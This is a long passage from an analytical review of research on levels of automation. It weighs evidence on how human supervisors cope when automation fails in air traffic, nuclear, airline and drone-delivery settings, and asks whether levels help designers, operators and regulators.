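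Other evidence on workload is also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies of partly automated cars found about the same workload as in manual driving. The Maastricht controllers' workload ratings did not depend significantly on how many flights the computer handled.

One of the 18 experiments went against the prediction on two measures. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment with ten levels, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people with more automation reported a higher workload (tau 0.80) and had better situation awareness (tau 0.60). The meta-analysis ranked the ten levels in a single order, although at some steps up that order the person also takes back some of the work.

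The team found the sharpest drop where automation moved from analysing a situation to choosing an action. Six experiments crossed this boundary, but only two of them have a result for performance after a failure, and the same three researchers ran both. The average tau in those two was −0.90, which weakly suggests that designers should keep the person involved in choosing.

Tau also leaves out the size of an effect, which a designer needs in order to weigh good days against bad ones. Suppose a controller with a modest aid resolves 95 per cent of conflicts when the aid works and 80 per cent when it fails. With a more automated aid, the figures are 99 and 50 per cent. If the aid fails in a share *f* of conflicts, the more automated one is better overall when

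0.99(1 − *f*) + 0.5*f* > 0.95(1 − *f*) + 0.8*f*,

which is true if *f* is below about 12 per cent. If the more automated aid resolved only 96 per cent of routine conflicts, the threshold would drop to about 3 per cent. The taus are the same in both versions, 1 for routine performance and −1 for failures, provided that the differences are statistically significant.

### The experiments with professionals

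In their 2018 critique, Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had participants who weren't students. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested airline pilots, and Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested air traffic controllers. Cummings and Mitchell (2007) recruited serving military staff for a futuristic task that overlapped with their expertise. Calhoun and colleagues (2009) also used military staff, but had them route drones, which was outside the participants' field.

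The meta-analysis lists these taus for them, with a dash where it had no result:

| Participants | Routine performance | After a failure | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots | 1 | – | – |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Military staff, futuristic task | 0 | – | 0 |
| Military staff, drone routing | −0.82 | – | 0 |

For routine performance, the four taus average 0.05, while those of the other 12 experiments average 0.66. So even the best-supported part of the prediction has almost no support outside the student experiments. The meta-analysis reported that participants' experience made no difference, but a comparison with so few professionals could easily miss a difference.

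The two experiments closest to drone traffic show that a zero in the table can leave out a significant effect. Metzger and Parasuraman had 20 experienced controllers look for conflicts on a medium-fidelity simulator while they did other tasks. An aid pointed out conflicts. The table gives zeros throughout for both experiments, but another account of the results reports that the controllers did significantly better with the aid in normal conditions (p = 0.01). When the aid was unreliable, they tended to do better without it, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.14).

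The controllers always used the unreliable aid last, when they had the most practice, and that practice may have hidden some of the harm. These results fit the lumberjack effect better than the row of zeros suggests. But they compare an aid with no aid, so they don't show that each further level of automation makes recovery worse. The zero for situation awareness is also weak evidence, because the experiment did not measure it directly. The meta-analysis also accepted indirect signs, such as failing to notice that the automation had made a mistake.

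Calhoun's team had people route several drones on a commercial simulator at different levels of automation. More automation went with worse routine performance (tau = −0.82), the opposite of the prediction. Tau takes this value when two of three levels tie and the third is either more automated and worse or less automated and better. When the automation was unreliable, people tended to be slower at higher levels, as predicted (p = 0.16). Neither result was statistically significant, which Calhoun's team attributed to having only six participants.

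The ranking method records such a result as a tie, whether there was no effect or six people were too few to show one. Jamieson and Skraaning are therefore right that the experiments with professionals give the prediction little support, but their case is weaker if they take the zeros as evidence that automation makes no difference to professionals. The table has only one experiment with professionals on performance after a failure, and its result leaned slightly towards the prediction.

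### A stuck valve in a nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested eight crews of licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control of a whole plant. Each crew followed written procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief system in four conditions, one manual and three with increasing software automation of the procedures.

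Every run began with a routine test of 16 small valves that control the larger relief valves. One of the 16 failed and left its relief valve stuck open. Crews could stop the leak by closing another valve in the same line, but many did not see this at once. A disturbance then occurred elsewhere in the plant, such as an electrical fault or a leak, during which the open valve could let the plant cool too fast and lose coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which set off the relief system again, and the crew faced the same problem a third time.

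The level of automation had no significant effect on how fast the crews responded or how well they performed. Their situation awareness scores rose with automation, contrary to the prediction. But at higher levels, the operators rated their cooperation with the software as worse and felt more out of the loop.

The experiment is one of four nuclear studies in Jamieson and Skraaning's slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. The data date from 2002, long before the meta-analysis, so nobody designed the experiment to test it. In another of the four, automated procedures improved routine performance but had no effect on performance after a failure. That study's published statistics imply only six participants. One slide describes them as mostly engineers who worked alone and didn't have to use the software, but a later slide lists them as licensed operators.

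A third study, from 2009, looked for operators who were "out of the loop", meaning that they had lost track of a largely automated plant. Automation took the simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. From 144 cases, experts picked 17 in which the crew had probably been out of the loop. After examining these more closely, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected harm was absent.

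The oldest study raises a different problem, which is how to determine the level of automation. In 1998, three experts designed six realistic scenarios and classed each as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the classes from records of how often and how long each automatic device had been active. They found that almost any classification was possible, depending on how they combined these measures. If two analysts can disagree on whether the same control-room shift had high or low automation, the level can't predict much about that shift.

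### Five objections to the nuclear experiment

Wickens and colleagues replied that the valve experiment was not a proper test, first because the plant had failed rather than the automation. The procedure software kept working, and highly automated software that works may well make a broken valve easier to manage. A fair test would have switched off the software or made it suggest wrong steps.

This is a sound objection to using the experiment as evidence against the meta-analysis, which counted only complete breakdowns of the automation. It is less convincing as a general rule about what counts as automation failure. With the valve stuck, the software could not go on to the next step, and the crew had to work out why. In slides for the National Academies, Wickens later gave a stuck hydraulic valve as an example of automation failure, along with software that does something the person didn't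 expect.

The objection about situation awareness is stronger. After each run, the operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the experimenters compared their ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. By the end of a run, the operators might also have finally understood a problem that had puzzled them for half an hour. So the rise in the score is poor evidence that automation improved awareness. The same objection applies to the indirect measures that the meta-analysis uses as evidence that automation harms awareness.

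Wickens and colleagues also thought that the operators' ratings deserved more weight, since these did show people feeling further out of the loop as automation increased. Ratings from professionals who know the job are useful, and a designer should want to know why they disliked the software. But the awareness ratings of the drone pilots who missed the failing battery showed that ratings can't substitute for measures of performance.

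The fourth objection was that eight crews might be too few to reveal a real effect. If the experimenters had only noted whether each crew was slower with high automation than without it, a significant result would have required all eight to be slower, because seven out of eight has a 7 per cent probability by chance. Even if automation slowed crews 80 per cent of the time, all eight would be slower in only 17 per cent of experiments (0.8⁸). The actual analysis was more sensitive because it also used the size of the differences, but eight crews is still a small sample.

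In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five objections and kept their sceptical conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, and the effects on response time (p = 0.78) and task performance (p = 0.70) were again far from significant. They put the power of this larger analysis at 94 per cent, so it would very probably have detected an effect of the size they assumed. That answers much of the fourth objection, though they could still have missed a smaller effect.

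Finally, the experiment didn't measure routine performance. Wickens and colleagues are right that nobody can observe a trade-off by measuring only one side of it. But the missing measure doesn't explain why the experiment found no sign that more automation made people worse at handling failures. Any such effect should appear whether or not anyone also times the routine work.

Critics later added that the crews met a stuck valve in every run, so the later ones were unlikely to surprise them. The experimenters replied that many crews still failed to find the solution, or found it late. On balance, the experiment is decent evidence that more automation does not necessarily make trained crews worse at handling a fault in the plant. It does not show how they would cope if the software misled them.

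### What counts as a failure

The argument about the valve grew into a wider one. Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argued that definitions of failure were either too narrow or too broad to test predictions about people. It offered a taxonomy with three main kinds of failure, which would look roughly like this in drone traffic:

- **Elementary failures**: the automation itself stops or malfunctions, for example when a supplier's conflict check crashes.
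- **Systemic failures**: the parts of a larger system combine badly. A faulty sensor might report the wrong height for company A's drone, so that the software faithfully keeps the drone clear of traffic at a height where it isn't flying.
- **Breakdowns in interaction**: the design doesn't suit the people. A drone might switch to a landing mode that its pilot can't see on the screen.

These failures differ in what the supervisor has to notice. An empty screen may make a software crash obvious. With the faulty height sensor, the screen looks normal, so the supervisor needs an independent reason to doubt it. Nearly all the experiments behind the lumberjack effect used a sudden loss of the automation or an unexplained mistake by it, so they may provide little evidence about systemic failures.

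Fifteen commentaries followed, and they varied in approach. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed a complementary classification. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, extended the idea to systems of many people and machines, which are closer to the shared airspace around Dallas. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discussed the concept's limits as the boundaries of the system expand.

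The aviation commentary *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argued that human factors specialists should concentrate on how a display conveys what the automation is doing. The display matters just as much when the automation works as designed and still surprises the crew. When a drone takes a long detour around a no-fly zone, as in the Delft experiments, it hasn't failed in any engineering sense, but the controller who placed the zone has lost some control over the drone.

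Several contributors agreed that experiments use too narrow a range of failures. Of 93 failures counted in experiments on automated driving, only two were systemic. On the first objection, even a defender of the lumberjack effect accepted that a failed valve was representative of many real failures. But there was no evidence with the proposal that people respond differently to the taxonomy's three kinds of failure, and its inventors were still testing systemic failures in a nuclear simulator. Until there is such evidence, the taxonomy is more useful for planning experiments than for predicting what a supervisor will do.

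### Twelve seconds slower

More recent evidence comes from simulated air traffic control. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) trained 204 students to accept aircraft into a sector, hand them off and prevent conflicts. The sector typically held eight aircraft. Half the students had software that highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and they had to decide which pairs would conflict. The other half had software that resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher.

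Both versions of the software missed the same six of the 30 conflicts over 90 minutes. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts they noticed. They also trusted the software more. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved, and workload showed only a weak tendency to be lower with more automation (p = 0.08).

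The slower recovery supports the lumberjack effect, and it appeared across the boundary between analysing and choosing. But the level was a weak predictor of how any one student would do. The published statistic, *t* = 3.27 with 200 degrees of freedom, implies that the level accounted for

3.27² ÷ (3.27² + 200) ≈ 5 per cent

of the variation in students' average recovery times. If the times followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen student with the more automated version would be slower than one with the less automated version about 63 per cent of the time. A coin would get it right 50 per cent of the time.

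The students' perceived workload was a better predictor of whether they would resolve a missed conflict at all. Every three minutes, the simulator paused and they rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. For each point a student's recent workload rating rose above their own average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue, the factor was 1.4.

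If more automation lowers a person's workload, it should also help them catch the automation's mistakes, which would offset some of the harm from watching instead of making decisions. The balance could differ between a quiet shift and a busy one at the same level of automation, which complicates the prediction. Griffiths and colleagues found no sign that these ratings predicted recovery differently in the two groups. They also failed to reproduce their own earlier results on trust and fatigue, so the ratings are not yet a sound basis for a company's alarm system.

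The experiment has the weakness that critics found in the meta-analysis, because its participants were students with a few hours' training rather than controllers. Failures also occurred every 15 minutes on average, which gave the students a reason to keep checking. Pausing every three minutes to answer questions may have kept them more alert than a real supervisor would be.

### When nobody can take over by hand

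In all these experiments, people could do the job themselves once the automation failed, even if slowly. The meta-analysis's term for this is a return to manual performance. In drone traffic, it is possible for only some functions.

A Flytrex pilot who notices rising wind can take over a drone and bring it back, so the lumberjack effect might apply to that job much as it does in the laboratory. If the effect delayed the pilot by the same 12.1 seconds, a drone and a helicopter closing at 60 metres a second would get 726 metres closer during the delay. The students were doing a different task, but their delay shows that an effect too small to predict an individual's performance can still be large enough to matter.

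By contrast, automation cannot erode people's skill at checking drone flight plans for conflicts by hand, because they never had it. Forty drones make 780 pairs. Even at one pair a second, a person would need 13 minutes to check them all, and most of the answers would be out of date by then. If the software fails, performance on the original task collapses whether the software used to recommend delays at level 4 or impose them at level 8, so the degree of automation would not predict the recovery.

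The people in the control room could still stop take-offs, order drones to land or give each company its own block of air. Situation awareness matters when choosing between these prepared fallbacks, because landing every drone is a poor idea if an ambulance helicopter is arriving at the roadside below them. In a 2021 talk for NASA, Wickens argued that transparent automation, which supports situation awareness, can reduce the problems that come with a failure. For a supervisor with no manual skill, the most useful thing to display might be which fallbacks are still safe.

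The criticism of student experiments may also apply less to drone supervisors. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis may support valid predictions for simple work, but doubt that it does for complex work by experts. A flight coordinator under the proposed Part 108 would not need a pilot's certificate, and might have more in common with a student after several hours of training than with a controller with 15 years' experience. If so, the student results could predict the performance of drone supervisors better than that of the professionals they are usually meant to represent. But work in a busy control room is more complex than a simple laboratory task, which is a reason to test drone supervisors directly rather than rely on results from other groups.

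Such tests would need failures to occur much less often than once every 15 minutes. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an "automation conundrum" in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively as automation becomes more reliable. With a system as reliable as the one Flytrex reports around Dallas, a coordinator could work for months without seeing a failure, and people often handle the first failure worst.

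How long a coordinator takes to notice a failure and start a safe fallback cannot be inferred from the software's level of automation. A company could measure this by making a simulated conflict check crash without warning late in an ordinary shift. It could then repeat the test with a different coordinator and a false height reading instead of a crash.

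## Whether levels help designers, operators and regulators

Engineers could use levels of automation to design a system, companies could use them to tell pilots how to run it, and regulators could base rules on them, even if levels are a poor guide to how people cope when software fails. The most direct evidence is about running a system, because several airlines tried levels in daily service.

### Airlines that gave their pilots levels

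PARC/CAST (2013), a working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots' unions, studied how airline crews use the systems that control an aircraft's path and speed. It found in interviews that some airlines' policies let pilots use whatever automation they thought appropriate, while others required the highest level possible in the circumstances.

Several of the airlines trained crews and flew with fixed levels, but dropped the levels after concluding that cockpit features have no single order. Pilots can separately select the autopilot, the automatic throttle, the display that guides steering and the flight management system, which works out the route. If each of the four could be on or off independently, there would be 16 combinations. A scale that adds one feature at a time has only five levels, so it would leave out 11 of them.

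The missing combinations can matter when a crew no longer understands what the aircraft is doing. Some policies told pilots to turn off all the automation and fly by hand until they understood the problem. PARC/CAST thought this might be too simple, because in some aircraft it could be better to disconnect the autopilot but leave the automatic thrust on.

*Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) describes a three-level scale that some operators still use: flying by hand, using the autopilot for short periods, and letting the autopilot follow the flight management computer for hours. Manual steering with automatic thrust has no clear place on this scale, so an instruction to drop to the lowest level could lead a pilot to turn off useful automation.

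The evidence about the airlines comes from interviews and doesn't show that flying became safer after they dropped levels. PARC/CAST also concluded that no single policy would suit every airline.

As an alternative, an advisory committee on airline training proposed in the FAA's *Recommendation 16-10* (2016) that airlines base their policies on the flight path instead of the automation. Under this approach, each pilot must know where the aircraft is going and where it should be going, and must be able to fly it there by hand. The autopilot and other systems are tools for that job. The committee warned that a policy about automation alone could shift responsibility for the flight path from the pilots to the machine.

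Company A could write its manual in the same way, starting with the job of keeping drones clear of helicopters and then listing the tools. But a remote pilot with ten drones can't fly them all by hand, so the company would need some other fallback.

A drone company might also have more success with levels than the airlines did. Pilots can safely learn its software's modes as levels if there are only three and each adds something to the one before. But the company will have the same problem as the airlines if pilots can switch on route planning, automatic avoidance and the preset landing rule separately, because that allows eight combinations.

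### Whether automation only takes over part of a job

For designers, the dispute is older than the ten-level scale. In 1951 Paul Fitts and colleagues wrote a report on air navigation and traffic control that compared the abilities of people and machines. According to the report, people were better at improvising and using judgement, for example, while machines were better at repetitive work and doing many things at once. This approach became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at" (*The ironies of human factors*, 2025).

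Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argued that no such list can settle how people and machines should work together. Applied to levels, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A level describes how much of a job the machine does and how much the person does.
2. A designer can tell what raising the level will do only if the rest of the job stays the same.
3. The rest of the job changes, because people have to adapt their skills and routines to the machine.
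4. Therefore, a designer who knows the level still doesn't know what work people will end up doing.

Suppose company A lets its preset rule choose how a drone responds to a helicopter. This raises the choosing stage from level 1 to level 7 and appears to give the pilot one fewer task. But the pilot now has to check the rule's choice, which means knowing which rule is in force, predicting where the drone will land, and noticing if the helicopter is heading for the same spot.

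Airline cockpits provide good evidence for the third premise. PARC/CAST found that automation reduces pilots' workload in much of normal flight but can add to it when plans change, such as when a crew must reprogram the system for a new approach. Data entry has also created new ways to make mistakes. One of the group's examples is an Emirates airliner that struck its tail at Melbourne in March 2009 after a data-entry error. Pilots are supposed to check each other's entries, but observers on ordinary flights found that crews often skipped the full check.

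Defenders of levels can accept all this but reject the second premise, because the four-stage model doesn't treat the rest of the job as fixed. Designers who use it already check how automation affects the people who remain. However, the model relies on designers being able to predict those effects well enough to choose between levels.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that levels can help designers. They quote a 1985 review by Price, who found that methods for dividing work depended on large amounts of data about human performance. Price wrote that such data did not exist, "and they probably never will". Whether levels help designers therefore depends partly on whether they predict performance, which is still disputed.

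Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, distinguish a machine's ability to manage by itself from its freedom to act without outside control. NASA engineers closely directed early Mars rovers that could have done more by themselves, because a failure would have been so serious. The opposite mistake is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify.

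A level describes a drone's freedom to act, so two drones at the same level can differ in ability. Drones that turn away from helicopters by themselves and report afterwards are at level 7, even if one detects every helicopter and another detects only those that broadcast their position. JARUS partly deals with this by tying each level to the conditions a function was designed for, but an inspector then has to read the conditions as well as the number.

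### Advice to abandon levels

The US Defense Department received blunt advice on the subject in the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The board advises the Secretary of Defense, and its task force had reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" that the department had paid for. It found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process" and recommended abandoning them. The argument has several steps:

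1. A mission consists of many functions, and several can run at once.
2. People and computers may share each function differently, and the division can change during the mission.
3. A vehicle can therefore be at several levels at the same time.
4. Engineers who aim for one level tend to concentrate on what the computer can do, and neglect how it will work with people.
5. The resulting designs are brittle, meaning that they work in expected conditions but adapt badly to surprises, and extra staff have to fill the gaps.

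The first three steps apply directly to drone deliveries. Company A's drone follows its route by itself while its pilot decides how to respond to a reservation, and a lost radio link changes who can decide. The last two steps are claims about engineers' behaviour, and they depend on what the task force observed in military programmes.

In one of its examples, planners expected to keep 20 uncrewed patrols in the air, but demand rose to 85 around the clock, and a single patrol could involve 170 people. The example shows how badly a plan can underestimate the staff that uncrewed aircraft need, but it doesn't show that levels of automation caused the mistake, since a sudden rise in demand would strain most designs.

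The Defense Science Board proposed that, instead of using levels, designers examine the work of everyone from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander, how that work changes during the mission, and what the system loses with each improvement. For example, software that finds the most efficient plan in familiar conditions may be slow to detect that the plan no longer fits. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a later briefing on the Defense Department's research, took this framework as its starting point.

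Engineers who automate oil drilling reached a similar conclusion. At a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in September 2014, Clinton Chapman of the oil services company Schlumberger presented two sets of levels, one by Sheridan and Verplank and one by Endsley and Kaber. A technical section of the society had been reviewing the idea of levels for five or six meetings. Chapman asked whether anyone in the room found the idea useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson asked for confirmation, Chapman replied that the section considered levels an abstraction not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

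Jamieson and Skraaning tell this story to support their own criticism of levels, and one group's silence doesn't show what engineers in general think. But these engineers had spent several meetings trying to use the idea, so their opinion deserves more weight than a first impression would.

There are also fewer independent critics than there appear to be. David Woods co-wrote both *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* and *The Seven Deadly Myths* and was one of the 34 members of the PARC/CAST group. The Defense Science Board cites Woods's research, and Bradshaw and colleagues wrote partly in response to the board. The airlines and the drilling engineers probably provide the most independent evidence, because they had tried to use levels in their own work.

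### The case for keeping levels

David Kaber defended levels of automation in 2018, in the opening paper of a special journal issue. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue was about whether research methods had fallen behind automated cars, trucks and drones. Kaber accepted that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results, and wrote that levels "have little import in terms of systems design" if nobody can connect them to what people do.

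As Jamieson and Skraaning report it, Kaber still had several reasons for keeping levels:

- Levels are handy, because designers can discuss a complicated system in a few words.
- They are the best thing human factors researchers have to offer designers, who shouldn't give them up without a replacement.
- SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineers, had adopted levels for automated driving, which suggests that practitioners find them useful.
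- Researchers can refine them by studying how people respond to particular kinds of automation.

In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) describes levels as a basis for conceptual design, the early stage when engineers compare broad ideas. Kaber had added detail to SAE's levels as an example of the refinement needed. Wickens also thought refinement could help.

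Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, asked how best to combine people with autonomous systems and set out the choices as five levels from the US road safety agency. At the middle level, the person must monitor the machine and intervene. Levels are useful here because a designer who reads that description should immediately ask, before building the system, whether anyone can do that for hours.

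Some of these claims don't conflict with the criticism. The Defense Science Board says Sheridan meant the levels as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine are interacting at a given time. It objects to turning that vocabulary into a development plan. It would probably have similar doubts about SESAR JU's timetable, but not about a controller and an engineer using the word "veto" to explain a level 6 design to each other.

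The two sides also largely agree about early design. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels offer an intuitive description, but argue that it may not hold once engineers work out the details. Their position is compatible with Kaber's view of levels as a basis for conceptual design. *To automate or not to automate* (2023) similarly notes that level taxonomies were largely descriptive and didn't explain how or why to give a task to a person or a machine.

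Researchers disagree about whether refining the levels will help. Kaber expects more detailed levels to match people's behaviour better. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that the concept itself is faulty, because more than 65 years of research on dividing jobs between people and machines has not produced reliable predictions for complex work. Settling this would require testing whether a refined scale can predict how drone supervisors perform in a system that its developers hadn't already studied.

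The two sides also disagree about whether levels help people ask the right questions. Jamieson and Skraaning found no useful guidance in research on levels when they worked on highly automated nuclear plants. They needed to know whether operators should deal with many separate automated devices or with one program that represents all of them, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should interact with that program. A drone company could likewise have a pilot receive messages directly from ten drones or through a single fleet program that sorts the messages by urgency. The level of automation for each flight could be the same in both designs.

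Kaber's argument that nothing better is available is the weakest of these. It might justify using levels in a first conversation about a design, where brevity helps. For detailed design, engineers can instead list who performs each function, under what conditions, and what happens when something goes wrong.

### Describing an aircraft and approving it

SAE's levels for cars, which run from 0 (fully manual) to 5 (fully automated), show how much a scale leaves out. Kaliardos, a specialist at the FAA, counts at least 24 separate pieces of work that the levels have to summarise (*Enough Fluff*, 2022). A car has to steer, control its speed, and respond to objects and events, both normally and after a failure. Each of these tasks also involves judging whether conditions are suitable, and each divides further into deciding and acting (3 × 2 × 2 × 2).

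If either a person or a machine could do each of the 24 pieces, there would be 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible arrangements. Most would make no sense, but six levels still can't describe many of the rest. At level 1, for example, the car controls either steering or speed, so two level 1 cars can leave the driver with different jobs. Jamieson and Skraaning add that the standard excludes automatic emergency braking, even though it affects who controls the car at a critical moment.

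Kaliardos accepts scales like this for describing systems in general terms. But when the FAA's specialists decide whether to approve an aircraft, they examine potentially hundreds of functions, including how the manufacturer has implemented each one and what the manufacturer assumes the crew will do. They don't use categories of automation, because the categories hide details they need.

The FAA's concept for air taxis has three such categories, which put the human "within", "on" or "over" the loop. Kaliardos finds the boundaries unclear. In the middle category, a person supervises the automation and can take full control when necessary or when they want to, which is how pilots already use the autopilot in many aircraft. Alerts that tell a person to act could belong in any of the three. The categories may be good enough to illustrate how air taxis could develop, but two inspectors could easily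 put the same aircraft in different ones.

EASA uses its AI levels, along with other factors, to decide how much evidence to ask for. A regulator can reasonably use a level to decide which applications need the closest review, but not as a substitute for that review.

### An allocation table for the ambulance helicopter

An allocation table, which lists each function and who performs it, is most useful if it also covers time. *System Modeling to Identify Agent Functions in Complex Human-Integrated Systems* applies such a method to conflicts in air traffic control. Someone or something has to detect and control both the current situation and the minimum time available for control. For company A, managing the time means knowing how soon the helicopter will arrive and perhaps slowing the drone to gain a few seconds.

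The table below shows one arrangement that company A might choose. The details are made up, but a real company would have to decide all of them.

| Function | Who performs it | Who can overrule it | Works only if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing conflicts between flight plans | Supplier's software | Nobody at company A | The other operator has filed a plan | The drone has to avoid the other aircraft in flight |
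| Tracking how soon the helicopter will arrive | Supplier's software | Nobody | The helicopter broadcasts its position | The pilot has to estimate the time |
| Choosing a response to the helicopter | Remote pilot | Operations supervisor | The radio link works and at least 30 seconds remain | The preset rule lands the drone |
| Turning away at close range | The drone | Remote pilot, if there is time | The helicopter broadcasts its position | The helicopter's pilot has to see the drone |
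| Setting the landing rule | Operations supervisor | The FAA | The supervisor knows where helicopters may land | The drone may land in a helicopter's way |

Suppose company A instead reported only that its operation was at JARUS's level 4, where the pilot doesn't have to watch but must be available. An inspector would learn that someone had to be on duty, and could ask how many drones that person was looking after. This is useful, but a company whose drones can use radar to detect any helicopter could report the same level.

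The table shows the inspector who notices a nearby helicopter. If the helicopter isn't broadcasting, neither the drone nor its software will detect it. The table also shows that the preset rule, which is supposed to take over when less than 30 seconds remain, depends on those broadcasts, because the software can't measure the remaining time without them. A single broken transmitter would therefore disable the automatic turn and could also prevent the landing rule from starting on time.

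A designer can use the table to compare alternatives. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues that describes allocation as fundamentally about making such comparisons. For example, if the rule took over at 60 seconds instead of 30, fewer drones would depend on a pilot's last-minute decision, but more would land when the pilot could have found a better solution.

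Tables take more work than levels. If each of the 17 participants in the network around Dallas listed 50 functions, the FAA would have 850 rows to read, and a software update could make some of them out of date. Levels would be much quicker to compare. But a good table contains details that can't be recovered from a level, and an inspector can usually use it to work out the level of each function.

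Dekker and Woods's criticism also applies to a table, because its second column still lists who does what. They thought designers should instead ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?" The columns for overruling and failure answer part of that question, since they show where one party has to take over from another, but they don't show whether the handover will work.

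Designers can therefore add requirements for teamwork. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that people and machines working together must be able to observe, understand and predict what each other is doing. At company A, for example, the pilot's screen could always show which landing rule is in force, where the drone would land now, and how long the pilot has left to choose something else. The company could test this by freezing the screen during a simulated shift and asking the pilot where each drone would land.
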